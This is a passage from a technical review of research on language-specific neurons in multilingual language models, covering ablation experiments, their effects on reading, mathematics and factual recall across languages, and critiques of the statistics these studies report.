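| Language | LAPE neurons | Belebele loss | MGSM loss | Single-language neurons | Belebele loss | MGSM loss |
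|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 188 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| Chinese | 715 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 27 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| French | 822 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 780 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Spanish | 619 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 616 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 4.6 | – | 199 | 6.8 | – |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 2.7 | – | 915 | 2.4 | – |
| Japanese | 871 | 6.2 | 23.6 | 247 | 6.6 | 15.2 |

Spanish gives the clearest comparison because the two sets of neurons are almost the same size. Removing the LAPE set lowers Spanish scores by 1.4 points in reading and 2.0 in mathematics, while removing the distribution-aware set lowers them by 7.1 and 8.8. A researcher who removed only the LAPE set could easily conclude that the model can solve Spanish problems almost as well without its Spanish neurons.

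When the researchers altered the single-language neurons, scores in other languages changed by an average of less than 0.2 points on both tests, and no other language lost more than 2.4 points on Belebele. This is stronger evidence of specificity than CRANE's because the researchers used the same tests for every language. But altering a language's own neurons lowered its Belebele score by an average of only 4.9 points, or 22% of the margin above guessing, so the model could still read much of what it could read before.

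The researchers also checked whether the damage came merely from moving neurons far from their usual values. They shifted random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, which is a much stricter control than matching the number of neurons. This raised the loss in predicting target-language text by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 nats for the single-language neurons, which more than tripled perplexity.

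Replacing a neuron's value with its average for other languages doesn't fully settle whether the model needs that neuron, because the new value may do harm of its own. In a French neuron, for example, it may falsely signal that the text isn't French. Setting the 188 English neurons to zero raised the loss on English text by only 0.011 nats, compared with 1.466 when the researchers used the average for other languages, so the answer depends heavily on whether zero truly turns a neuron off.

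Chinese is the exception in the table because so few of its neurons are exclusive to it. Of the 403 neurons that the method associates with Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B, 376 (93%) also belong to at least one other language. The proportion for Chinese is 88% in SmolLM3-3B and 83% in Qwen3-4B. For Indonesian in Llama 3.1 8B, it is only 8%.

The largest group of these neurons in Llama is shared only by Chinese and Japanese. Altering its 232 neurons raised the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese, whereas altering the 27 neurons exclusive to Chinese raised the Chinese loss by less than 0.01. An experiment that removed only the exclusive neurons would leave nearly every ability intact, including the ability to read Chinese.

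These percentages depend on which seven languages are in the comparison. Without Japanese, many neurons in the Chinese-Japanese group would presumably count as exclusively Chinese. Adding Korean or Cantonese could mean that some single-language neurons count as shared.

### Language or script

Chinese and Japanese have many characters in common, so some of the neurons they share may respond to script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by converting sentences into the Latin alphabet and running LAPE again. They used two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

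In Llama 3.2 1B, LAPE picked almost entirely different neurons for Hindi in its usual script and Hindi in Latin letters. It should have picked much the same ones if those neurons responded to Hindi as a language. Across the languages with non-Latin scripts, the neurons common to both versions typically made up less than 30% of all those picked for either. The Latin versions also shared almost no neurons with English, so the model wasn't simply treating them as English text. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the selection much less, which suggests that the neurons depend more on characters and vocabulary than on grammar.

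Automatic conversion can produce spellings that people rarely use, and a model may process them differently from ordinary Hindi in Latin letters. But Verma and colleagues report the same separation in the larger models, which handle the converted text better.

Silencing "Hindi neurons" may therefore mostly impair a model's handling of Hindi's usual script and leave much of its knowledge of the language intact. Verma and colleagues also found that text generation depended most on units that stayed the same when a sentence's surface form changed, so neurons that LAPE selects only because of a language's script may be among the less important ones.

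## Whether losing a language costs mathematical reasoning

Many of the experiments described so far either barely damaged the target language or tested reasoning in the damaged language. In August 2026, Armstrong and colleagues avoided both problems by silencing enough neurons in Mistral-7B to wreck its ability to predict Chinese text, then giving the model mathematics problems in English.

### Choosing the neurons

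They compared four kinds of text: English Wikipedia articles, Python programming problems, and Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translations. For each neuron $n$, they averaged the size of its activation, ignoring the sign, over each kind of text $d$. If that average is $M_{d,n}$, the neuron's share for $d$ is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

A neuron that averages 0.6 on Chinese, 0.2 on code and 0.1 each on English and Spanish has a Chinese share of 0.6. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each of the four. Unlike LAPE, the share depends on how strongly a neuron responds, but like CRANE's ranking, it sets no minimum activity level.

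Armstrong and colleagues first set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation across all four kinds of text, because removing those damages everything. This partly addresses a weakness in Tezuka and Inoue's experiment, where the damage could have come from removing a few neurons that the model needs for nearly all text. But this step would miss less active neurons, which can be just as essential.

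They then took the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each kind of text and set them to zero in every layer and at every token. Each set has about 4,600 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, 5,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 9,200 in Mistral-7B. "Chinese neurons" is a loose name for such a large set. The four sets together cover about 8% of each model's neurons, but only 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons have a share above 60% for any kind of text. So on average, only about one silenced neuron in twelve (Llama) to one in seven (Qwen) had a share that high. Some of the others may contribute a fair amount to processing other kinds of text.

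### The damage matrix

To see what each cut did, Armstrong and colleagues measured the model's average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on all four kinds of text. From this they subtracted the loss after silencing an equal number of random neurons:

$$\Delta_{d' \to d} = \text{NLL}_d(S_{d'}) - \text{NLL}_d(S_{\text{rand}})$$

Here NLL is the loss, $S_{d'}$ is the set of neurons chosen for $d'$, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ is the random set. The results form a four-by-four grid called a damage matrix. Its diagonal gives the damage on the kind of text whose neurons were removed, and the other entries give the damage on the other kinds of text.

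Silencing Mistral's Chinese neurons raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats more than the random cut did, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000. The same cut raised its loss on English by 0.013 nats, or about 1% in perplexity. A cut a quarter of the size still raised its loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

| Model | Average damage to the targeted text (nats) | Average damage to other text (nats) |
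|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | +0.006 |

The negative values mean slightly less harm than the random cut did. Armstrong and colleagues also divide the first figure by the second and report ratios of up to 595 to 1. Those ratios mean little, because the second figure is an average and can be close to zero when large gains and losses cancel out. They stress that the four sets of neurons barely overlap, but the scoring makes overlap unlikely, since a neuron's shares have to add up to 1. The size of the damage is much better evidence that these neurons matter to one language and not to the others.

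### Mathematics scores after each cut

Armstrong and colleagues then gave each damaged model the same 150 GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the difference from the random cut in brackets.

| Neurons silenced | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 (+1.3) | 16.0 (−13.3) | 32.0 (−2.0) |
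| Code | 18.7 (−17.3) | 5.3 (−24.0) | 18.0 (−16.0) |
| Spanish | 32.0 (−4.0) | 29.3 (0.0) | 30.7 (−3.3) |
| Chinese | 34.7 (−1.3) | 19.3 (−10.0) | 34.7 (+0.7) |

In their abstract, they describe accuracy without the Spanish or Chinese neurons as "at or below random", apparently meaning that removing these neurons did no more harm than removing random ones. That is true in only two of the six cases, Spanish in Llama and Chinese in Mistral. In three of the other four, the extra loss is small enough that it could be due to chance, but Llama lost 10 points more without its Chinese neurons than without random ones. They also conclude that mathematics depends on code neurons rather than English ones, which fits Qwen and Mistral but not Llama, which lost 13.3 points without its English neurons.

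With 150 problems, the margin of error is wide. Llama solved 29 problems without its Chinese neurons and 44 without the random ones. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.193 \times 0.807}{150} + \frac{0.293 \times 0.707}{150}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 points. The loss of 10 points is therefore about two standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 20. Both runs used the same problems, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller. On the other hand, the table contains nine comparisons for human languages, and one of them could easily reach two standard errors by chance.

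The results that suggest no loss are also uncertain. For Chinese in Mistral, the difference of +0.7 points has a standard error of about 5.5, so a loss of nearly 10 points is still possible. Only the code result is secure in all three models, at more than three standard errors in each.

These calculations account for chance in the choice of problems but not in the choice of random neurons. Armstrong and colleagues drew only one random set per model, and every bracketed figure in a column depends on it. Qwen scored higher after the random cut than before it, so removing its Spanish neurons is listed as a loss of 4.0 points, even though Qwen solved more problems without them than it did intact. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues call the figures for Qwen conservative because of this high random score, but comparing against a score that is too high makes the losses look larger. Removing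 the code neurons lowered Qwen's score by 17.3 points compared with the random cut, but by only 12.0 compared with the intact model.

### What an English test can settle

GSM8K is in English, so the Mistral result suggests only that the model can solve English problems about as well with its Chinese neurons removed as with random neurons removed.

The Mistral result is consistent with all three views of language neurons. The separation view predicts it. Tran and colleagues argue that models have particular neurons for reasoning in particular languages, and if so, solving English problems wouldn't require the Chinese ones. Armstrong and colleagues also found that Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the last layers, which in the three-stage account of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues produce text rather than solve problems. The result does count against the stronger claim that the neurons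 most selective for one language do reasoning that is needed in every language.

A test in a third language would be more informative. If removing Mistral's Chinese neurons made it fail problems in German but not in English, that would suggest that its other languages depend on something it can do without in English.

A little evidence comes from languages other than English. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that Korean neurons in the early layers are highly active on general tasks but notably less active on mathematical ones. This fits the separation view, but lower activity doesn't show that a model could do mathematics in Korean without those neurons.

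Factors other than reasoning can also change GSM8K scores. Armstrong and colleagues let the models write at most 256 tokens per problem, so if removing neurons made a model wordier, it could run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Their intact Llama-3.2-3B scored 37.3%, hardly better than the 34.0% that *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) reports for the 1-billion-parameter version, so the token limit may well have lowered the larger model's score. Shomali and colleagues also found that zeroing a tiny fraction of Qwen3-4B's weights markedly improved its English GSM8K score, mainly because the model formatted its answers better.

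### Why code neurons matter for mathematics

The large losses from silencing code neurons may come more from disrupting arithmetic than from disrupting code. Of the four kinds of text, the programming problems probably contain the most calculation. A neuron that helps a model add would then be more active on those problems than on Wikipedia articles or translated sentences, and would count as a code neuron under the share score.

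Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, give good reason to take this seriously. They wrote the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code, and gave them to three Llama models, including the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. For each format, they looked for neurons in the later layers whose values affected the probability of the right answer. A small group of neurons did so in all three formats. Replacing these neurons' values with their averages quickly ruined the models' answers, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

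When a model solved an arithmetic problem in one format but not in another, they also copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The problems had only one step, so the experiment provides little evidence about planning solutions to longer problems. But GSM8K also requires arithmetic, so a model that can't add will fail it even if it plans well.

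Larger models show a similar link between code and mathematics. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and groups arithmetic, logic and code as formal reasoning. Silencing the neurons for one formal task lowered accuracy by an average of 32.0% on the other formal tasks, but by 3.0% on tasks in language, social reasoning and physical reasoning.

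Another possible explanation is that models learn to reason by reading code. Zhao, Fang and colleagues tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) by training models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs. They replaced the programs with other text to keep the total the same. Leaving out the programs had little effect on GSM8K and improved scores on harder mathematics. Both versions still included text that mixes code with explanation, which may provide some of the benefit. So a model doesn't seem to need standalone programs to learn this kind of mathematics, although a model trained on code and mathematics may still use the same neurons for both.

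Adding English word problems as a fifth kind of text would help separate code from arithmetic. Neurons that respond equally to word problems and code would have a lower code share, and many would drop out of the code set. If silencing the remaining neurons still caused a drop of 16 points or more, the effect would have to come from something more specific to code.

### The training-data explanation

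Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences between models in the Chinese results to training data. On their account, a model would develop Chinese neurons that are also used for mathematics if it was trained on a lot of mathematics in Chinese, but not if it was trained on little. They did not measure these amounts and describe them as "presumed".

The results also don't follow the expected order. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* describes its training text as mainly English and Chinese. Qwen would therefore be expected to have trained on more Chinese mathematics than Llama, and to lose more. Yet Llama lost the most, while Qwen lost only 1.3 points, or two problems, which is within the margin of error of Mistral's result. The supposed trend across the three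 models is therefore only a difference between Llama and the other two.

Llama-3.2-3B may be easier to damage. It lost 8 points even after the random cut and had the largest losses from the English and code cuts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because removing its Spanish neurons did no more harm than removing random ones. Repeating the random cut would be an easy first check. To test the training-data explanation, researchers would need models trained on different, known amounts of Chinese mathematics.

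### Academic subjects

Armstrong and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why academic subjects, unlike languages, seem to lack dedicated neurons. Chinese and English text consist largely of different tokens, so training on each adjusts partly different neurons. English questions about cells and English questions about equations have similar grammar and vocabulary, so training on them adjusts mostly the same neurons.

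They scored neurons on four groups of exam questions: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Although a classifier could tell these groups apart, no neuron passed the 60% threshold for any of them. For at least 99% of neurons, the highest share for any group was 38.8% or less, where 25% would mean no preference.

The damage was more uneven than their word "flat" suggests. Silencing a group's top 2% of neurons lowered its own score by an average of 0.121 to 0.181, depending on the model, and the other groups' scores by 0.031 to 0.076, beyond the loss from silencing random neurons. They call the unit "accuracy points", but the figures are almost certainly fractions, because losses that small in percentage points would be less than one question per group. If so, a group lost 12 to 18 percentage points on its own questions and 3 to 8 on the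 others. This damage was far less selective than the damage to languages, but it suggests some specialisation by subject. Elementary science is an exception, because silencing its neurons hurt every group.

Abilities appear easier to separate when neurons are chosen by their effect. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used seven tests covering law, medicine, mathematics, common sense and translation. For each test, they ranked neurons by how much zeroing them should lower the probability of the right answer, then silenced the top 0.5% in seven models. In three of the models, this mostly hurt the test used to choose the neurons, while in the two Qwen3 models scores collapsed on nearly every test. They then excluded the neurons that ranked high on all seven tests, and report that silencing the remaining top neurons for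 each test harmed only that test in every model.

Their scores are hard to interpret because many fell to about zero. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.0% on PIQA, a common-sense test with two options per question, after losing its PIQA neurons. Like the model that scored zero in Tezuka and Inoue's experiment, it had probably stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored. The tests also differ in format and partly in language, so a neuron specific to one test could be involved in processing its format rather than its subject.

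### Parameters that languages share

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse in *Math Neurosurgery*, whether a model keeps its language ability after losing mathematics. They looked for individual weights important for mathematics but not for general language tasks. Setting those weights to zero removed a model's ability to do mathematics without significantly affecting its general language ability.

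Shomali and colleagues applied the method to GSM8K in English, German, French and Hindi. The weights for mathematics overlapped across languages more than expected by chance, mostly in the middle layers, but were far from identical. This partial overlap is evidence against both a single set of mathematics weights for every language and a separate set for each. English had the most mathematics weights and Hindi the fewest. In many layers, Hindi overlapped more with German and French than with English. This could be because the non-English languages share mechanisms that English does not, although Shomali and colleagues note that the larger English set would lower its measured overlap anyway.

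*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* separates shared from language-specific weights more directly. The researchers trained six models further on novels in English, Chinese and French. They scored each weight, for each language, by its size multiplied by the total size of the training updates that the text called for. The weights with the highest sums across the three languages formed a shared core. To find weights specific to language $A$, they ranked all the weights within each language, turned the ranks into percentiles $P$, and calculated

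$$S_A = P_A - \max(P_B, P_C)$$

A weight at the 99th percentile for Chinese, the 60th for English and the 70th for French scores 0.29 for Chinese, while a weight at the 99th percentile for all three scores zero. This scoring keeps weights that matter equally to every language out of a language-specific set, whereas PLND has no step to exclude them.

Zeroing the top 1% of core weights in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. Guessing evenly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model did much worse than guessing. According to the researchers, zeroing the top 1% of weights specific to one language caused more selective impairments and preserved the model's overall function, but they give no perplexity figures for this.

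They were mainly interested in the brain, and used the models' internal states to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60.32%, while removing the weights for one language mainly affected predictions for its native speakers. The researchers acknowledge that the 60.32% drop may be partly because the model no longer worked at all.

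The researchers did not test reasoning. A mathematics test would be pointless for the model without its core, because it can no longer write a sentence to give an answer. The models that lost only their Chinese or French weights would be much better to test, provided that the researchers first measured how much Chinese or French each had lost.

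## Whether facts survive when a language is removed

Recalling a fact, such as the capital of Peru, may depend on a model's languages in a way that arithmetic doesn't. Addition works the same in French and Thai, so a model can use one method for both. But a model learns each fact from text, and a fact may appear thousands of times in its English training text and never in its Thai text. The model could store the fact once for use in every language, or separately for each language it learned the fact in.

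Models often answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) examines this problem. Models may store facts separately for each language, or they may store a fact once and fail to retrieve it in some languages.

### What each kind of storage predicts

Suppose a model can name the capital of Peru in both French and English. The table shows how silencing different neurons should affect its answers.

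| Neurons silenced | Language of the question | If the model stores the fact once | If it stores the fact in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French language neurons | French | Probably wrong | Probably wrong |
| French language neurons | English | Right | Right |
| Neurons for the fact, found with English questions | French | Wrong | Right |

Silencing a model's French neurons can't show whether it stores a fact separately for French or shares it across languages, because a model that can no longer read French will fail the French question in both cases. To find out, a researcher has to silence the neurons the model uses to recall the fact and then ask the question in another language.

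The usual selection rules also tend to miss neurons that hold facts. PLND keeps a neuron only if it matters for every document in a language's sample. A neuron that stored the capital of Peru in French would matter for very few documents, so PLND would leave it out. LAPE would probably miss it too, because it selects only neurons that are often active. Facts stored in French could therefore survive the removal of the "French neurons" even if the model stored them separately from facts in English.

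### Common-sense knowledge

In 2024, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used X-CSQA to test their claim that models retrieve knowledge in many languages through the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. They silenced one language's PLND neurons in either the feed-forward blocks or the attention of those layers. The table shows the accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would give 20%, and "others" is the average for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian.

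| Neurons silenced | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 37.5 |
| Language neurons, middle feed-forward | 57.5 | 37.5 | 61.2 | 35.1 |
| Language neurons, middle attention | 33.7 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 28.9 |
| Random neurons, middle feed-forward | 57.5 | 39.5 | 61.0 | 37.0 |
| Random neurons, all middle-layer components | 56.0 | 38.7 | 60.7 | 36.3 |

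Removing the feed-forward neurons lowered scores in the other languages by 2.0 points in Vicuna and 2.4 in Mistral. English scores fell by 0.3 points in Vicuna. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report a drop of 0.1 points for English in Mistral, but their baseline of 61.7% makes it 0.5. In both models, English did no worse than it did after removing random neurons from the same blocks.

The other five languages all lost a little accuracy in both models, from 0.4 points for Russian in Vicuna to 3.6 points for Chinese in both models. These losses fit the claim that the neurons help with knowledge in their own language, but most of that knowledge survived. In Vicuna, accuracy in the other languages fell from 19.5 points above guessing to 17.5.

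Silencing the attention neurons did far more damage. When the other languages' neurons were silenced, as in the other experiments, the English score fell by 24.1 points in Vicuna and about 10 in Mistral. The strangest result was in Vicuna, where silencing the "German" attention neurons lowered the English score by 23.0 points and the German score by only 0.4, so those neurons don't seem to be specific to German. This test also had no control that silenced random attention neurons in the middle layers only. Doing so lowered Mistral's English score on MGSM, so part of Mistral's loss here may come from the location of the silenced neurons.

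X-CSQA is a weak test of factual recall. Its questions cover everyday matters that appear often in text in any language, while a fact such as the name of a company's founder may appear only rarely. The model also chooses from five options, so it only has to recognise a plausible answer, and general associations between words may be enough for that. Neurons that matter little on X-CSQA could still matter for recalling names and dates.

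### Neurons for a type of fact

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, came closer to the third row of the table of predictions. They started from English questions covering 12 relations, such as "is the mother of" or "is the chief executive of", and looked for neurons in LLaMA-2 that respond to a relation regardless of the person or company in the question.

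For each relation, they collected questions that the model answered correctly and four times as many questions about other relations. They then treated each feed-forward neuron as a simple classifier, using its average output over a question's tokens as the score. Average precision measures how well such a score ranks the target questions above the rest. If $P_k$ is the share of target questions among the $k$ highest-scoring ones, and $R_k$ is the share of all target questions found by that point,

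$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

A neuron that always gave a higher output on "mother" questions than on any other would score 1. One that responded at random would score about 0.2, since one question in five is a target. The 3,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.4% of those considered in the 7-billion-parameter model, counted as the relation's neurons. Most were in the middle layers.

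Liu and colleagues set these neurons to zero and tested 50 other facts for each relation, about different people, companies or places. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations. Silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference on average over ten draws. The effect varied a lot between relations. Silencing only 50 neurons cut accuracy on stars' constellations from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still around 20% with 50,000 neurons silenced.

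They then translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and silenced the same 3,000 neurons. Accuracy fell in nearly all the languages, even though the neurons had been identified using only English questions. Shared storage would explain this result, which is hard to reconcile with a separate recall mechanism for each language.

But a neuron for a relation needn't store any facts. The tested facts were about people and places that weren't used to choose the neurons, so these neurons probably help identify which relation a question is about. A model could use the same neurons to recognise a question about someone's mother in French and English, then retrieve her name from a different place for each language. The experiment is therefore good evidence that languages share a step in recall, but much weaker evidence that they share stored facts.

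In one exception, involving the 13-billion-parameter model, silencing the neurons associated with the country a landmark is in wiped out accuracy in English but not in German. Liu and colleagues conclude that models handle some relations separately in each language. Another possibility is that the neurons respond partly to the wording of the English questions, since the study used only one or two English templates for each relation. For some relations, the Chinese and Japanese results add little evidence because the intact models already did very badly in those languages.

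The facts that survived tended to be common. Liu and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and answer appear together in Dolma, an open training dataset they used as a stand-in for LLaMA-2's unpublished data. Surviving facts appeared more often for most relations, but the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model (p = 0.03, versus 0.11 in the smaller one). If frequency makes facts harder to erase, everyday knowledge should survive better than the name of someone's mother, so X-CSQA, which tests everyday knowledge, may understate the damage to rarer facts.

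### Reasoning transfers better than knowledge

The main case that models store facts separately for each language comes from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*. They further trained four 7-billion-parameter models on tasks in English, then tested them on the same tasks in nine other languages. Some tasks required the model to recall facts, while others included all the necessary information in the question.

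Their measure, the cross-lingual transfer ratio, starts from the questions that a model gets right in the source language $s$ and asks how many it also gets right in the target language $t$:

$$\text{XLTR}(s,t) = \frac{\dfrac{|C_s \cap C_t|}{|C_s|} - A_r}{1 - A_r}$$

Here $C_s$ and $C_t$ are the sets of correct answers in the two languages, and $A_r$ is the accuracy from guessing. Suppose a model gets 100 four-option questions right in English and 85 of those right in German. The ratio is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 80%.

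To test reasoning without recall, Hu and colleagues wrote problems in arithmetic, rearranging lists of words, and logic with invented names. The ratio was often above 90% in seven of the nine languages. Exceptions included Arabic and Hebrew in LLaMA-2, which reads both languages poorly. The ratio for Hebrew rose above 95% in models built on LLaMA-2 or Mistral with extra training on Hebrew. The language in which the models learned the task, whether German, Chinese, Arabic or Hebrew, made no significant difference.

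To test recall, Hu and colleagues used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The ratio was significantly higher in every language when the prompt supplied the facts. In LLaMA-2, it rose as the number of facts supplied increased from none to one, two and then all of them. They found the same pattern on a second dataset, QASC.

The transfer ratio exaggerates this difference, though, because it treats lucky guesses in English as knowledge. Imagine a model that knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions, in English and German alike, and guesses the rest independently in each language. It would get about 70 right in English, and 55 of those right in German. Its ratio would be

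$$\frac{55/70 - 0.5}{0.5} \approx 0.57$$

even though the two languages share all its knowledge. If supplying facts let it answer 80 questions without guessing, the ratio would rise to 0.89. Some of the improvement that Hu and colleagues attribute to removing the need for recall could therefore come from having fewer guesses. Restricting the comparison to questions that the model answers correctly under several wordings would reduce the problem.

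They also compared which feed-forward neurons are active when LLaMA-2 processes the same question in different languages. If $S^l(x)$ is the set of neurons active on question $x$ in language $l$, and there are $|\mathcal{L}|$ languages, the overlap is

$$\text{NAO}(x) = \frac{|\mathcal{L}| \cdot \left|\bigcap_l S^l(x)\right|}{\sum_l |S^l(x)|}$$

If two languages each have 100 active neurons and 60 are common to both, the overlap is 0.6. The overlap was significantly higher for reasoning problems than for factual questions, especially in layers 6 to 25. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that models reason with shared neurons but store knowledge in different neurons for different languages.

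The overlap could simply reflect how similar the text is across languages, since more similar text would tend to activate more similar neurons, wherever the model stores its facts. An arithmetic problem contains the same digits in every language and ends in the same kind of multiple-choice options, while a factual question may share few words with its translation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't identify particular neurons for reasoning or knowledge, and they didn't silence any.

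### Facts that the model fails to retrieve

Two later papers reach nearly the opposite conclusion about storage. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) traced how LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M process factual questions layer by layer. At each layer, they used the model's internal state to rank the words in its vocabulary and checked how high the correct answer ranked, both in the language of the question and in English.

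In LLaMA-2, both versions of the answer began to rise in the ranking at about layer 12. At layer 28 the English version began to fall, while the version in the question's language kept rising. Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for different questions across languages. States for questions about different relations began to diverge at about layer 9. States for questions about the same relation but with different answers, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, began to diverge at about layer 12. States for the same fact stayed similar across languages until layer 28. The model therefore seems to identify the relation first, then find the answer, and then convert it into the question's language.

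They trace many errors to that last step. When they asked LLaMA-2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in English in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. They report that a linear shortcut past the final layers improved accuracy and consistency between languages.

This explains how a model can have a fact and still get the question wrong, but the internal states don't show where the fact came from. Separate neurons for Chinese and English questions could both add a vector that points towards "Ottawa". The answer would then look the same in the middle layers even though the model had stored the fact twice.

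*Bridging the Language Gap*, an AAAI 2026 paper by Sun, Huang and colleagues, makes some of the strongest claims for shared storage. They studied two-step questions in Qwen2.5-7B, such as what the capital is of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian.

To find the neurons responsible, they compared a run that gave the right answer with one that didn't. For each neuron $n$, they estimated how far copying its value from the first run into the second would restore the right answer:

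$$A(n) \approx \frac{\partial\,\text{Metric}}{\partial a_n(x_c)}\,\big(a_n(x_r) - a_n(x_c)\big)$$

Here $a_n(x_r)$ and $a_n(x_c)$ are the neuron's values in the successful and failed runs, and the metric is 0 for the failed run and 1 for the successful one. If a neuron's value is 1.2 in the successful run and 0.2 in the failed run, and each unit of increase would raise the metric by 0.3, the neuron scores 0.3.

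Many of the highest-scoring neurons were the same across languages. One of them promotes the word "Washington" in both English and Chinese. Silencing the top 50 neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while silencing random ones barely changed it. When Sun and colleagues amplified a group of "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the model answered the Italian question correctly. They conclude that the knowledge is shared and that attention fails to retrieve it when the question is in Italian.

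The correction is weaker evidence than they suggest. Amplifying "America" tells the model where Anna Faris is from, which is the first step, so the experiment can't show that the model could have recalled this in Italian. Toronto isn't the capital of Canada either, so confusing the two countries can't be the only mistake. A neuron that promotes "Washington" in every language is a shared way of expressing an answer, not a stored link between the United States and its capital.

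The choice of attention heads also matters less to their repair than they suggest. Training the 40 most important heads on Japanese questions raised average accuracy across eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%. Training what appear to be the 100 least important heads raised it to 17.6%, about two-thirds as large a gain.

### Testing recall directly

In another example, Sun and colleagues suppressed the Italian-specific neurons, activated the Chinese-specific ones and asked a question in Italian. The model answered correctly in Chinese, so in this case it could still retrieve the facts with its Italian neurons suppressed. One example can't show how often this would work, and activating the Chinese neurons may have helped with more than the choice of language.

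None of these experiments systematically silences neurons specific to one language and then tests recall of names, dates and places. Tezuka and Inoue tested short factual answers on MKQA, but most of the neurons they silenced weren't specific to one language. The gains that Zhao, Guo and colleagues report on M-MMLU suggest that models keep exam knowledge when the language signal is weakened, but they removed directions instead of neurons.

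A direct test would start with facts that the intact model can reliably recall in both French and English. A researcher would silence the French neurons, confirm that the model's French had got worse, and ask for the same facts in both languages. Correct answers in either language would count, because a model that answered a French question with the right name in English would otherwise seem to have lost the fact. Supplying an English translation alongside each French question would help show whether a wrong answer came from lost knowledge or from misreading the question. To test whether both languages rely on the same stored fact, the researcher would then use French questions alone to find the neurons involved in recalling it, silence them, and ask again in English.

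## Whether language neurons help a skill cross from one language to another

A model trained on a task in English can often do it in Vietnamese, though usually less well. If Vietnamese neurons help a model handle Vietnamese, strengthening them might help it transfer the skill from English. Mondal and colleagues tried this in 2025, first by overwriting the neurons' values and then by retraining the neurons, but neither method helped consistently.

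### Overwriting the neurons' values

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) in English, either on 100,000 XNLI examples or on question answering, and tested them in languages where scores tend to be low. During the test, they set the test language's neurons to either zero or a statistic of the neurons' values on Wikipedia text in that language. The table shows the results for neurons chosen with LAPE. XNLI scores are accuracy and XQuAD scores are exact match, both in per cent.

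| Test and model | Language | Unmodified | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Llama | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| XNLI, Llama | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| XNLI, Llama | Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| XNLI, Nemo | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| XNLI, Nemo | Hindi | 76.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
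| XNLI, Nemo | Urdu | 66.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 65.4 |
| XQuAD, Llama | Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
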